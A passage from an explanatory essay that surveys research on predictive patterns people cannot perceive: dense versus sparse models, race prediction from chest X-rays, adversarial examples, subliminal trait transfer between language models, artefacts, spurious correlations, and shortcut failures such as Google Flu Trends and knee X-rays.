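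Later work has found effects of similar size. *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles* (Matz, Menges and colleagues, 2019) predicted the income of 2,623 Americans from their Likes and status updates, with a correlation of up to 0.43. Adding the Facebook data to a model that already included a range of socio-demographic variables improved its predictions, raising the correlation to 0.49. Stillwell worked on both this study and the earlier one, so the test was not wholly independent. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* (2024) summarises two meta-analyses of personality and social media. One found correlations from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion, and the other found an average of about 0.3.

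Correlations of this size are useful for comparing large groups but poor for judging one person. The review *Toward Psychoinformatics* points out that a correlation of 0.40 means that predictions and test scores share 16% of their variance. An advertiser can profit from such predictions across a million users, but an employer who used one to judge a single applicant would often be badly wrong.

### Dense and sparse patterns

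The Likes model has 55,814 weights when described in terms of Likes and 100 when described in terms of components. Statisticians call a pattern sparse if only a few features have nonzero weights, and dense if many or all do. The invented blood test is as dense as possible. But if most real patterns are sparse, people should usually be able to replace a long formula with a short one and lose little accuracy.

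*Economic Predictions with Big Data: The Illusion of Sparsity* (Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri, 2021) used a model to estimate how dense six well-known data sets were. In the model, each predictor has a nonzero weight with probability q, so a higher q means a denser data set. The nonzero weights come from a bell curve centred on zero, whose width the model also estimates. A narrow curve shrinks the weights, which helps avoid overfitting without dropping any predictors. The paper treated all values of q from 0 to 1 as equally likely at the start, so that neither a sparse nor a dense result had an advantage.

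| What the model predicts | Possible predictors | Observations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of US industrial production | 130 | 659 months | About 30 predictors, but no particular 30 |
| Economic growth of countries | 60 | 90 countries | Dense |
| Return on US shares above Treasury bills | 16 | 68 years | Little information either way |
| Returns of individual US shares | 144 | About 1.4 million | In between, with the choice of predictors unclear |
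| Murder rates in US states | 284 | 576 | Sparse |
| US court rulings on the taking of property | 138 | 312 | Dense |

Only the murder data had a clear short list of predictors, with one, income squared, included 65% of the time. For industrial production, the best models used about 23% of the predictors, but many different selections did about equally well, probably in part because the predictors overlap. Giannone and colleagues tested the models on held-out data. Except on the murder data, models with a handful of predictors generally did worse, and an average over many models usually beat the best single small model.

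They also explained how researchers could mistakenly infer sparsity. A popular method called the lasso minimises the prediction error plus a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, which sets many weights to exactly zero. In simulations where all 100 predictors had some effect, the lasso kept far too few. It dropped predictors whose individual effects were small, even though their combined effect was not. A researcher who used it on the blood test would get a short list of measurements even if most of the measurements mattered.

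Fava and Lopes (2020), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Sparsity*, replied to an earlier version of the paper. They argued that the model itself leaned towards density. A predictor with a tiny weight fits the data almost as well as one with a weight of zero, so the model may include it for no good reason. To test this, they added two columns of random numbers to five of the data sets. The model almost always left them out of the murder data, but it included one of them 71% of the time in the data on share returns above Treasury bills. (They drew only one pair of random columns for each data set, so a different draw might have given a different figure.)

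Fava and Lopes then replaced the bell curve for the weights with one that has fatter tails, which makes a few large weights more plausible. In the industrial production data, only 7 of the 130 predictors now appeared more than half the time. In the court data, the number fell from 106 to 30. Fava and Lopes say that their results do not contradict the conclusion that economists shouldn't assume sparsity without evidence. But the results do undermine the count of predictors, which depends on an assumption about what weights usually look like. Because the experiments concern which predictors the model includes, they largely don't affect the forecasting results of Giannone and colleagues. *Combining Shrinkage and Sparsity in Conjugate Vector Autoregressive Models* (2020) set out to show, on US data from 1959 to 2018, that adding sparsity to shrinkage can improve forecasts even where there is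 little evidence of a sparse pattern.

Sparsity also depends on how people code the data. Suppose that crime is the same in the south, east and west of a country and higher in the north. If an analyst measures every region against the south, only the north needs a weight. If the analyst measures every region against the north, the other three all need one. The predictions are identical, but the first description is sparser. *The Fragility of Sparsity* (Kolesár, Müller and Roelsgaard, 2023, revised May 2026) shows that such choices matter in published work. The paper re-runs a study of abortion and crime that had used the lasso to choose control variables, and varies only which redundant columns to drop. The estimated effect on violent crime ranged from −0.109 to −0.216. Ordinary regression gives the same answer under any of these codings.

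Kolesár and colleagues also devised two tests of whether sparsity holds, and both tended to reject it in all three studies they examined. One of these, the abortion study, uses nearly the same data as the murder example, the only one of the six that had looked sparse to Giannone and colleagues. The findings may be compatible, because Kolesár and colleagues were estimating a causal effect, and leaving out many small influences can harm such an estimate more than it harms a forecast. Still, the test results are a reason to be careful with even the clearest case of a short list.

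An example from genetics helps to explain why short formulas can predict well even when the pattern is dense. In *Bad estimation, good prediction*, Bratsberg, Thoresen and Goeman (2025) studied a model in which a few hidden factors, such as biological pathways, drive both the outcome and the activity of thousands of genes. The best weighted sum then uses a very large number of genes, because each gene's activity is a noisy measurement of the same factors. But a few genes already provide most of the information, so the lasso can predict well with a short formula. They proved an upper limit on the lasso's prediction error that falls as the number of genes grows.

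In a small simulation with two hidden factors and three noisy copies of each, the lasso predicted new cases better than a method that spreads weight across correlated features, but the other method came much closer to the correct weights. Bratsberg and colleagues also cite a 2005 study of breast cancer survival, in which several different sets of 70 genes from one data set predicted equally well. Such redundancy is one reason simple models often do about as well as complex ones. It also means that one published set of 70 genes is a useful test but not a definitive list of the genes behind survival.

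In the blood test, by contrast, the measurements are independent, so none can stand in for another and the model needs all 2,500. A short list of features explains little in either case. It predicts well when features are redundant, but other features could have been listed instead, and it predicts badly when features are weak and independent. A short list is a good explanation when a few features dominate. Bratsberg and colleagues think this is the exception in genomic data, although they allow that it may be true of some data on single-letter differences in DNA.

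The most recent argument for sparsity comes from finance. *The Virtue of Sparsity in Complexity* (2026) compares two ways of combining a very large set of candidate signals about asset returns. Both fit the past data exactly, but the sparse combination gives most signals a weight of zero, while the dense one does not. On new data, the dense combination performs better when there are fewer candidates, and the sparse one performs better once the set is large enough. The sparse combination's advantage depends on whether it selects signals related to average returns.

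This doesn't settle the dispute with Giannone and colleagues, who asked about the original variables. They note that any model is sparse under some recoding chosen afterwards. With more candidates, some short list is more likely to predict well, but people can read that list only if they understand its entries. If each entry is a formula in hundreds of measurements, a list of five is no easier to put into words than the blood test.

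## Signals in images and text that people do not perceive

A doctor could read any of the 2,500 measurements in the invented blood test, since each is a number with a label. With images and text, people can look at the signal and still miss it, because it lies in differences they do not perceive. This is a second reason why people fail to recognise patterns, and it often occurs together with the first.

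In a hypothetical set of chest X-rays, each 320 by 320 pixels, the brightness of each pixel varies between patients with a standard deviation of 20 grey levels. In patients with some condition, half of the pixels, scattered over the image, are on average a quarter of a grey level brighter, and the rest are a quarter of a level darker. Nobody could see this difference, which is only 0.0125 standard deviations per pixel. But if all 102,400 pixels varied independently, combining their weak signals would give an AUC of 0.998. Correlation between neighbouring pixels would lower this figure, but a network can still measure shifts that are far too small for people to see.

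### Race in chest X-rays

Radiologists generally believed they could not tell a patient's race from an X-ray. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) found that neural networks can. The researchers used patients' self-reported race (Asian, Black or White), which they treated as a social category and not a biological one. Their three collections of chest X-rays came from about 209,000 patients. Their main network had AUCs of 0.97 to 0.99 on held-out patients from the collection it was trained on, and 0.91 to 0.98 on patients from the other two. Networks trained on other kinds of image had AUCs of 0.96 for chest CT scans (0.87 and 0.90 on outside data), 0.92 for neck X-rays and 0.81 for mammograms.

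The networks might have detected something else that differs between the groups, such as body weight or disease. To check this, Gichoya and colleagues gave simpler models data on these suspected factors without the images.

| Information given to the model | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Breast density | 0.54 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Disease labels | 0.61 at most |
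| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.65 at most |

The network also had AUCs of 0.91 to 0.95 on patients whose X-rays showed no disease. When the researchers clipped the brightest pixels to remove information about bone density, the AUC for Black patients stayed at about 0.95.

These tests rule out each candidate as the whole explanation, but a combination could still account for much of the result. The disease labels' AUC of 0.61 corresponds to a separation of 0.39 standard deviations, and an AUC of 0.97 to one of 2.66, so about 45 independent signals as weak as the labels would be enough to reach 0.97. An X-ray also contains more detail than a label. For instance, it shows how enlarged a heart is, while the label may record only that it is enlarged. Gichoya and colleagues accept that a combination of such features may be partly responsible. One of their results supports this,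 since a network trained on data with an equal distribution of disease had an AUC of only 0.75. Balancing the data may have left too few images for training, or disease may matter more than the labels suggest.

The researchers also tried to find where in the image the signal is. A low-pass filter blurs an image and leaves broad areas of light and dark, while a high-pass filter leaves only edges and fine texture. Networks performed well after either kind of filtering, unless the blurring was severe. They still did well on images so strongly high-pass filtered that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays. They also did better than chance on images of 4 by 4 pixels.

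Information about race is spread across the X-rays. Gichoya and colleagues divided each image into nine squares and found that removing any one of them had little effect on the network's performance. In most cases, one square alone was nearly as good as the whole image. They then used a method that maps which areas most influence the network's output, and covered those areas. The AUC was still at least 0.67, which can be a large drop from 0.97, so the covered areas do matter, but the rest of the image also contains information about race.

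Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, asked three radiologists, each with more than ten years' experience of chest imaging, to judge sex, age and race from 480 chest X-rays. The radiologists did fairly well on sex but hardly better than guessing on race. On the same images, a simple classifier had an AUC of 0.78 for Black patients, using the learned features of CheXzero, a network not trained to detect race. The radiologists had not practised the task, however, so the study does not show what they could learn to perceive.

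### Confounders and X-ray settings

A confounder is a property, such as age, that is correlated with both the image and the label. Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022), in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, studied how confounders affect race prediction in more than 500,000 ultrasound videos of the heart. A network trained at Stanford predicted sex with an AUC of 0.93 at Stanford and 0.85 at Cedars-Sinai, a hospital in Los Angeles. It predicted race less well, with AUCs of 0.71 to 0.74 at Stanford and 0.63 to 0.71 at Cedars-Sinai.

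Duffy and colleagues then changed the mix of patients in the training data. When men made up half of both the White and the non-White patients, the AUC for predicting race was 0.57. The AUC rose as they moved towards a data set in which every White patient was male and every non-White patient female, reaching about 0.84, the same as for predicting sex. Changing the age mix had the same effect, but changing the racial mix hardly affected the prediction of sex or age. The network had apparently learned to detect sex or age and used it as a substitute for race.

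This shows how a confounder can let a model predict race, but the imbalance in real data is usually much smaller. At Cedars-Sinai, 58.5% of White patients and 54.1% of Black patients were men. A model given only each patient's sex would separate those two groups with an AUC of 0.52. Many confounders would have to add up to reach 0.97. Duffy and colleagues also say they cannot extend their findings to other kinds of medical image.

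The settings of the X-ray machine are another possible source. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) reports that these settings affect race prediction, and that reducing their influence also reduces a model's tendency to miss disease in some groups. If a hospital uses a portable machine for its sickest patients, and one racial group is more often among them, traces of that machine in an image become evidence of race. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues investigated the related idea that the signal is in the shades of grey rather than in the physical structures shown (*Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, 2023). Gichoya and colleagues had found that average brightness predicted race no better than chance (AUC 0.50), but two images with the same average can have very different numbers of dark, medium and light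 pixels.

*RadDiff* (2026), which describes differences between sets of X-rays in words, concludes that race prediction is largely due to non-biological confounders. It also finds that a network relied on irrelevant cues in the images and missed disease more often in Asian than in White patients. Gichoya and colleagues have some evidence that equipment alone does not explain race prediction. Their networks still predicted race on images from a single machine or hospital. They also point out that two of their collections came from sites that X-rayed all patients in the same locations and by the same process. But staff can choose different settings for different patients on the same machine.

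Work on other data suggests that the signal has several sources. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* examined heart MRI scans and found that networks mostly used areas outside the heart, including fat under the skin and image artefacts. They still predicted race accurately after the researchers removed the heart from the images. Because the networks used both the patient's body and flaws in the image, even this result has no single explanation. In *Bias in vital signs?*, a model distinguished Black from White patients by their vital signs, with an AUC of 0.74, or 0.78 in a group of 1,064 patients matched exactly for age. Differences in health, care or measurement can therefore reveal race even without images.

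For chest X-rays, researchers have identified several factors that plausibly contribute to the AUC of about 0.97, but no set of properties that fully explains it. It is also unclear how high the AUC would be if hospitals took every image with the same settings and the groups were alike in age, health and build.

Gichoya and colleagues could predict race from the learned features of a network trained to detect disease, and they saw a risk that such networks rely on race. Glocker, Jones and colleagues replied in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (2023) that finding race in a network's features does not show that the network uses it. Suppose that two learned features, h₁ and h₂, vary independently on the same bell curve. If the disease score is h₁ + h₂ and the race score is h₁ − h₂, a test would find race in the features, but the disease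 score would contain no information about it.

### Photographs that look mislabelled

Computer vision researchers had earlier found signals that people cannot see, through the mistakes of image classifiers. In a well-known example, a network correctly labels a photograph of a panda, but after a change to the pixels that nobody can see, it labels the photograph a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. An input altered in this way to fool a model is called an adversarial example.

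Small changes can have such a large effect because they add up. A model might score an image with a weighted sum of 100,000 pixel values, each between 0 and 1, using weights of 0.02 or −0.02. If someone brightens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.004, about one grey level, and darkens every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount, the score rises by 0.004 × 0.02 × 100,000 = 8. That could raise the score from −4 to 4, and the model's probability from 2% to 98%. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only 0.025.

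Many researchers thought that networks made these mistakes because they had overfitted noise in the training images. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued instead that networks use patterns that really do predict the label but that people do not notice. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

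average of y · f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

This means that the feature tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. It is robustly useful if it still points the right way on average after an attacker has made the most harmful change δ from an allowed set:

average of [lowest value of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

Suppose the allowed changes can shift a feature by up to 0.5. A feature with an average of 0.8 still averages 0.3 in the worst case, so it is robust. A feature with an average of 0.3 can fall to −0.2, so it helps with ordinary photographs but an attacker can reverse it. Ilyas and colleagues call the second kind useful but non-robust. This definition depends on the allowed changes and does not mention human perception. But researchers allow only changes that people hardly notice, so a feature that these changes can reverse is probably one that people do not see.

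To find out whether non-robust features are useful on their own, researchers trained a network on photographs that look mislabelled. For example, they took a photograph of a dog, altered its pixels slightly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat, and labelled it "cat". People could still clearly see a dog. The researchers altered and relabelled the whole training set this way, trained a new network on it, and tested that network on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

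In one version, the researchers picked the new class at random. In the other, they used a fixed rule, such as labelling every dog as a cat. The fixed rule is the harder test because a network that relied on what people see would learn to call dogs cats, and would then mislabel ordinary images of dogs.

| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a restricted version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
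| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new class chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten classes, so guessing would be right about 10% of the time. The new networks had learned something about real cats from pictures that don't look like cats to people.

Ilyas and colleagues also trained five network designs on the photographs altered by the fixed rule. The designs that learned most from these photographs were also fooled most often by adversarial examples made for the original network. This helps explain why an adversarial example for one network often works on another. Both networks have learned similar non-robust features.

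In their paper, Ilyas and colleagues discuss objections from Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran. Goh pointed out that the alterations might add faint traces of features people can see, such as a cat's outline. He showed that this leak could account for a small part of the accuracy in the random version. It is less of a problem under the fixed rule, where the visible features point to the wrong class. Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not use non-robust features, and a new network learns nothing useful from them. This shows that some adversarial examples are just faults of a model. Ilyas and colleagues accept this, since they claim only that useful non-robust features exist and that networks will use them unless training discourages it.

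The dispute is now about how general non-robust features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) tested whether they are also useful to networks trained by other methods, as they should be if they are general properties of photographs. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates adversarial examples that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit weaknesses in one particular set of weights. On this view, the title of the 2019 paper is only partly right, because adversarial examples can be of either kind.

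### A preference passed on through numbers

Language models can pick up a trait from text in which people find no sign of it. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes their design. Researchers give one model, the teacher, a trait such as a love of cats and collect its answers to unrelated requests. They train a second model, the student, on those requests and answers, then ask it about the trait. In an example from *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), researchers tell the teacher that it is obsessed with cats and ask it to continue a list such as "845, 778, 982". A student trained only on such lists sometimes names the cat as its favourite animal.

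Cloud and colleagues filtered the data to remove explicit references to the animal. They also shuffled the numbers across all the teacher's answers, which kept the numbers but destroyed their order and their link to the requests. This sharply reduced the effect in one OpenAI model, so they concluded that the signal was mainly in the sequences and not in particular numbers. They did not find the effect when the teacher and student had started from different random weights.

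They also had a theoretical result that could explain why a shared start matters. Under certain conditions, training on a teacher's outputs moves a student towards the teacher if both started from the same weights. A simplified version shows why. Let the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting weights by a small change Δ, and let g be the gradient of the model's output on some input, meaning how much the output changes with each weight. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about g·Δ. With squared error and step size η, one training step changes the student's weights by η(g·Δ)g. The part of this step that lies along the teacher's change is proportional to

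η(g·Δ)² ≥ 0

A square cannot be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher's change, whatever the input is about. Lists of numbers can move the student toward that change just as questions about cats can, provided that g·Δ isn't zero. If the student starts from different weights, its gradient differs from the teacher's, and the square becomes a product of two different numbers, which can be negative, so the guarantee no longer holds. The result concerns the direction of the student's change, not its size, so it does not show that any particular trait will transfer strongly.

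Tang, Anand and Paulo (*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, 2026) tested whether the teacher and student models need to share a starting point. They used small language models, mostly from the Pythia family, and compared each student with control students trained on numbers generated by an ordinary model. They counted how often a student gave the target animal a higher probability than any control did.

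| What teacher and student shared (Pythia) | Runs that beat every control | Median rise in probability in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of training data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

A shared start is therefore not necessary, but the effect in this experiment was usually small without one. Preferences even passed between models of different designs. Tang and colleagues note that their strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long training that also made the students worse at language.

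They also found that part of the signal is just how often each number comes first. They counted these frequencies in the biased teacher's lists, then replaced the numbers in an ordinary model's lists with random draws at the same frequencies. These lists kept 40% to 92% of the effect in the Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in another family, OLMo. Much of the signal in Pythia is therefore a set of number frequencies, which people could write down in a table but would not notice while reading the lists. For example, if a number came first in 1.2% of lists instead of 1.0%, it would do so about 120 times in 10,000 lists instead of 100.

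Inside the model, the trait can correspond to a single steering vector, which is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that a vector taken from the student produced the trait when added to the original model, and that removing the vector eliminated nearly all of the effect. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies traits from the changes in a student's weights, without using the training data. A person who can find nothing in the number sequences in the training data may therefore still be able to name the trait by examining the student.

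It is still unclear whether the effect depends on LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights. The title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, but Tang and colleagues also found it when they trained all the weights. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, report that students sometimes develop a preference for something similar to what the teacher preferred, rather than the same thing.

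### Lens flares and birds' feathers

A pattern that predicts well but that people can't perceive may be a property of the world that human senses miss, or a product of the instrument or model. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner responds to the experiment with mislabelled photographs by arguing that researchers were wrong to consider only signal and noise. A pattern can also be an artefact, which helps with prediction, as a signal does, but arises partly from how the instrument or model processes the data.

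The bright shapes of a lens flare, for example, show roughly where the sun was and how strong it was, but they were not present in the scene itself. Their form depends on both the sun and the lens. Similarly, in the Gibbs phenomenon in mathematics, a sum of smooth waves used to approximate a sudden jump overshoots next to the jump. The overshoot is an excellent guide to the jump's location but not to its height.

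Artefacts pass the usual tests for a pattern. A model that uses lens flares to locate the sun will work on held-out photographs, and the flares also meet Dennett's criterion because they allow a shorter description of the photographs. Both tests can show that the data contain a pattern, but not whether it comes from the scene or the camera.

A pattern that people cannot see is not necessarily an artefact. Many birds have an extra type of colour receptor and can see contrasts in feathers that look uniformly dull to most people. These contrasts may be essential for understanding why a mating display works. Buckner therefore thinks it is too hasty to dismiss non-robust features just because they look like errors to people.

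He adds that the classification depends on what people want to know. Lens flares are part of the picture if a film director adds them on purpose. Similarly, a trace of the machine's settings in an X-ray is an artefact to someone who studies anatomy, but it may be the finding for someone who studies whether a hospital treats its patients equally.

Subliminal learning is unusual because researchers know the source of the signal. They gave the teacher model its preference, so how often each number appears in its lists is evidence about the teacher, not about cats or numbers. The pattern is still real, and student models with different starting weights can pick up some of it. Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that a feature reflects the world outside them.

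Buckner proposes three ways to make progress. Researchers could classify non-robust features and find out which design choices produce each type. They could look for the same feature with methods that differ as much as possible, since an artefact of one method is less likely to appear in the others. They could also test whether changing the feature changes anything else. By analogy, if a person's migraines always occur in a certain forest, treating them does nothing to the forest, so the visual disturbance they cause is not a property of the trees. Buckner also gives the example of networks that predict how proteins fold, possibly by using complex patterns spread along the whole chain. If chemists could alter such a pattern and get the fold they wanted, that would be strong evidence that the pattern is not just an artefact. Buckner doubts that researchers in every science can require such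 evidence, and suggests that some may have to accept a pattern because it holds up in many different situations.

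## Telling a real signal from an artefact, and when accuracy is enough

Buckner suggests that researchers sometimes have to accept a pattern because it holds up in many different situations. But a good test score can come from a chance correlation or a shortcut as well as from a signal that carries over to new situations. A chance correlation turns up because somebody searched through many candidates and kept the best. A shortcut predicts the right answer in the data at hand but has nothing to do with what the developers want the model to detect. *There Are No Shortcuts to Anywhere Worth Going* gives the example of a text label added to a medical image. A network that relies on the text label scores well on images that have it but fails badly on others.

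| What the model has found | Score on its training cases | Score on new cases from the same source | Score on cases from another source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance correlation | High | No better than guessing | No better than guessing |
| Shortcut | High | High | Usually much lower |
| Signal that carries over | High | High | High, or slightly lower |

### False finds among 2,500 features

Suppose the laboratory in the invented blood test had picked 2,500 measurements unrelated to the disease. About 125 of them would pass a significance test at the 5% level and look like discoveries. If the laboratory tested those 125 on a second group of patients, only about three would pass again with the difference in the same direction.

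With 200 patients in each group, the 125 false finds would differ between the groups by an average of about 0.23 standard deviations by chance. If the laboratory added them up as before, the sum would separate the same 400 patients with an AUC of about 0.97, but its AUC on new patients would be 0.5.

Held-out data exposes this only if the held-out patients played no part in building the model. If a laboratory uses all 400 patients to pick its 125 measurements, then sets aside 100 patients for the test, it will still get an AUC far above 0.5. Reusing the test patients many times causes a milder form of the problem. If a team scores 1,000 worthless models on the same 100 patients, half of whom are sick, the best model will have an AUC of about 0.69.

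The laboratory could also use a stricter threshold. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each measurement would have to pass at the 0.002% level, and the chance of any false positive would be at most 5%. But this also rejects real signals that are weak. A measurement with a true difference of 0.05 standard deviations would need about 14,600 patients in each group to have an even chance of passing, whereas 3,200 in each group were enough for all 2,500 such measurements combined to reach an AUC of 0.94. When a pattern consists of many weak signals, it makes more sense to test the whole prediction once, on new patients, than to test the features one at a time.

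### Regularities that must appear in large databases

The former *Wired* editor Chris Anderson claimed in 2008 that with enough data "the numbers speak for themselves" and science no longer needs theories. Calude and Longo (2016), in *The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data*, replied that a large enough database must contain regularities whatever its subject. They mainly use Ramsey theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how large a collection must be before some kind of order is unavoidable.

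In the standard example, any party of six people includes three who all know one another or three who are all strangers to one another. Each guest must either know at least three of the other five or be a stranger to at least three of them. If a guest knows three, then either two of those three know each other, and form a trio of acquaintances with her, or none of them do, and the three are strangers to one another. If she is a stranger to three, the same reasoning applies with acquaintances and strangers swapped.

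Long enough strings of digits also contain unavoidable patterns. All 512 strings of nine binary digits contain three equally spaced identical digits, although the eight-digit string 01100110 does not. General theorems extend this to longer patterns, more symbols and relations among any number of variables. Calude and Longo conclude that any type of correlation chosen in advance will appear in a big enough database, even one filled by tossing coins. They call a correlation spurious if it appears in a randomly generated database. They argue that most correlations are spurious because most long strings of digits are random, in the sense that no program can compress them much.

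The mathematics is sound, but it has less bearing on actual databases than this suggests. The guarantee applies only to databases of a size that *The Biological Consequences of the Computational World* (2017), which restates the theorem informally, calls "huge". For binary strings, Calude and Longo quote a conjecture that 2 to the power k² digits are enough to force k equal digits at equal distances. For k = 10 this is about 10³⁰ digits. But a million coin tosses would already contain about 100 million such sequences by chance, so in practice the problem is the same as with the 125 false finds. The remedy is also the same, which is to test predictions on held-out data. Three equal digits at equal distances in a string of nine give no information about the tenth, so a prediction based on them will fail that test.

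The claim about most correlations also counts every possible database equally. Calude and Longo calculate that a random string of 2,048 binary digits has less than a 1 in 10⁸² chance of being 13.6% compressible. They take the 13.6% from a report of what compression programs achieve on average, so real files are evidently nothing like a random sample of all possible strings. There is no reason to think that medical records are like one either.

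It is more useful to measure how much regularity a database contains beyond the unavoidable minimum. Pawliuk and Waddell (2017), in *Using Ramsey theory to measure unavoidable spurious correlations in Big Data*, tried this on 16 votes by the 435 members of the US House of Representatives in 1984. They called two members similar if their votes differed no more than a set number of times, and counted the trios in which all three pairs were similar or all three were dissimilar. A theorem from 1959 guarantees that at least 24.8% of trios will be like this however the members vote. At every cut-off for similarity, the share was at least 27.1% for all members, 39.9% for Democrats and 46.1% for Republicans. Pawliuk and Waddell describe correlations above the minimum only as "potentially meaningful". They are right to be cautious, because an uneven mix of similar and dissimilar pairs also raises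 the share. If 80% of pairs, chosen at random, were similar, 52% of trios would be all similar or all dissimilar.

Calude and Longo also argue against predicting from past cases without a theory. If 100 numbered balls start in one urn and a randomly chosen ball switches urns every second, the expected wait until all 100 are back in the first urn is 2¹⁰⁰ seconds, about 3 trillion times the age of the universe. Waiting for the past to repeat itself exactly is therefore futile. But most predictions don't need an exact repeat. When 60 balls are in one urn, the next move takes a ball out of that urn 60% of the time, and an observer could learn this from a record of earlier moves. The argument is strongest for systems in which many things matter at once and cannot be summarised by a few quantities.

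### Beans, beer and knees

In *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) deliberately trained networks to predict two things that knee X-rays should not reveal, whether a patient avoided refried beans and whether they avoided beer. They used more than 25,000 X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American study of joint disease. The AUC was 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* adds that the networks came with spurious saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output. A reader who saw only the maps might have believed that the knee joint shows whether a patient avoids beans.

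The networks were relying on the circumstances in which staff took the X-rays. *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer—they don't*, an account from Dartmouth Health, where Schilling and Hill work, mentions differences in equipment and markers of the clinical site. The researchers found that the algorithm could learn even the year of an X-ray from the image, which confirms that the images contain such traces. They tried to remove the cues, with only marginal success. Hill explains that when they prevented a network from learning one cue, it would learn another that it had not used before.

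Even a weak cue like this can be enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the patients attended a clinic where 63% avoid beans and half attended one where 37% do. A network that recognised only the clinic would predict bean avoidance with an AUC of 0.63. It would do equally well on held-out patients, because they attended the same two clinics. The pattern is real by Dennett's criterion, because it allows a shorter description of the labels, but it relates bean avoidance only to where people have their knees examined.

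### Google Flu Trends

Google's flu predictor was more believable than the bean detector because its inputs made sense. *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data* (Ginsberg et al., 2009) started with the 50 million most common search queries in the United States. For each of nine regions, it compared the weekly frequency of each query with the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness, as reported by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). One small model per query and region makes 450 million models, the number that impressed Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier.

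Ginsberg and colleagues then ranked the queries by how well they fitted and added them together from the top of the list. The fit was best with 45 queries. The finished model had a single input, the share of all searches that matched one of the 45:

log-odds(visits for flu) = β₀ + β₁ × log-odds(flu searches)

On held-out data from 2007–08, its estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures. They were also available sooner, because the CDC took a week or two to collect its reports.

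The model first failed seriously in spring 2009, when it missed the first wave of the H1N1 pandemic. In the training data, flu had always come in winter, so searches about unrelated winter activities, such as high school basketball, fitted the flu figures well. The held-out year also had an ordinary winter flu season, so testing on it could not show how much the model depended on the time of year.

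Google revised the model, which then erred in the other direction. In *The Parable of Google Flu*, Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) found that it overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. At one point in the 2012–13 season, its estimate of the share of doctor visits that were for flu-like illness was more than double the CDC's. They suggested two causes. Google had originally chosen the model's search terms by matching 50 million queries to only 1,152 data points, and it kept changing its search engine. It had begun to suggest related searches and to offer possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms, which probably increased searches about flu even when flu itself had not increased.

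A simple projection from CDC figures that were a few weeks old was more accurate than Google Flu Trends. Combining the two was more accurate still, so the searches contained some information that the older CDC figures lacked. Google stopped publishing the Flu Trends estimates in 2015.

This model's failure shows that a model can be readable, plausible and accurate on held-out data, and still stop working when people's behaviour or the source of the data changes. The failure is not an example of harm caused by opacity, because people could read the model easily.

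### One network, two hospitals

Pizzochero and Ratti measured how well a pattern learned from one hospital's tissue slides works on another's. Two Dutch hospitals, Radboud University Medical Center and Canisius Wilhelmina Hospital, each supplied ten slides of lymph nodes from breast cancer patients. The hospitals had prepared and stained their slides differently. Pathologists had marked the tumours, and the researchers cut the slides into thousands of small patches, half with cancer and half without. They trained five networks on slides from Radboud, holding out two slides each time. The average AUC was 0.98 on the held-out slides and 0.94 on all 34,904 patches from Canisius Wilhelmina.

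The small drop supports Pizzochero and Ratti's view that the networks had learned signs of cancer and not only traces of Radboud's methods. But the share of pairs that the networks ranked in the wrong order tripled, from 2% at Radboud to 6% at the other hospital. The figures are also less certain than the number of patches suggests, because there were only ten slides per hospital and patches from the same slide resemble each other.

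This problem is milder than the one with the knees. Every training patch had Radboud's stain, whether or not it contained cancer, so the stain alone could not predict the label and could only affect what cancer looked like. If most of the cancerous patches had come from one hospital and most of the healthy ones from the other, the networks could have learned to tell the hospitals apart, and their AUC on held-out patches would have been just as high.

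### What the tests can rule out

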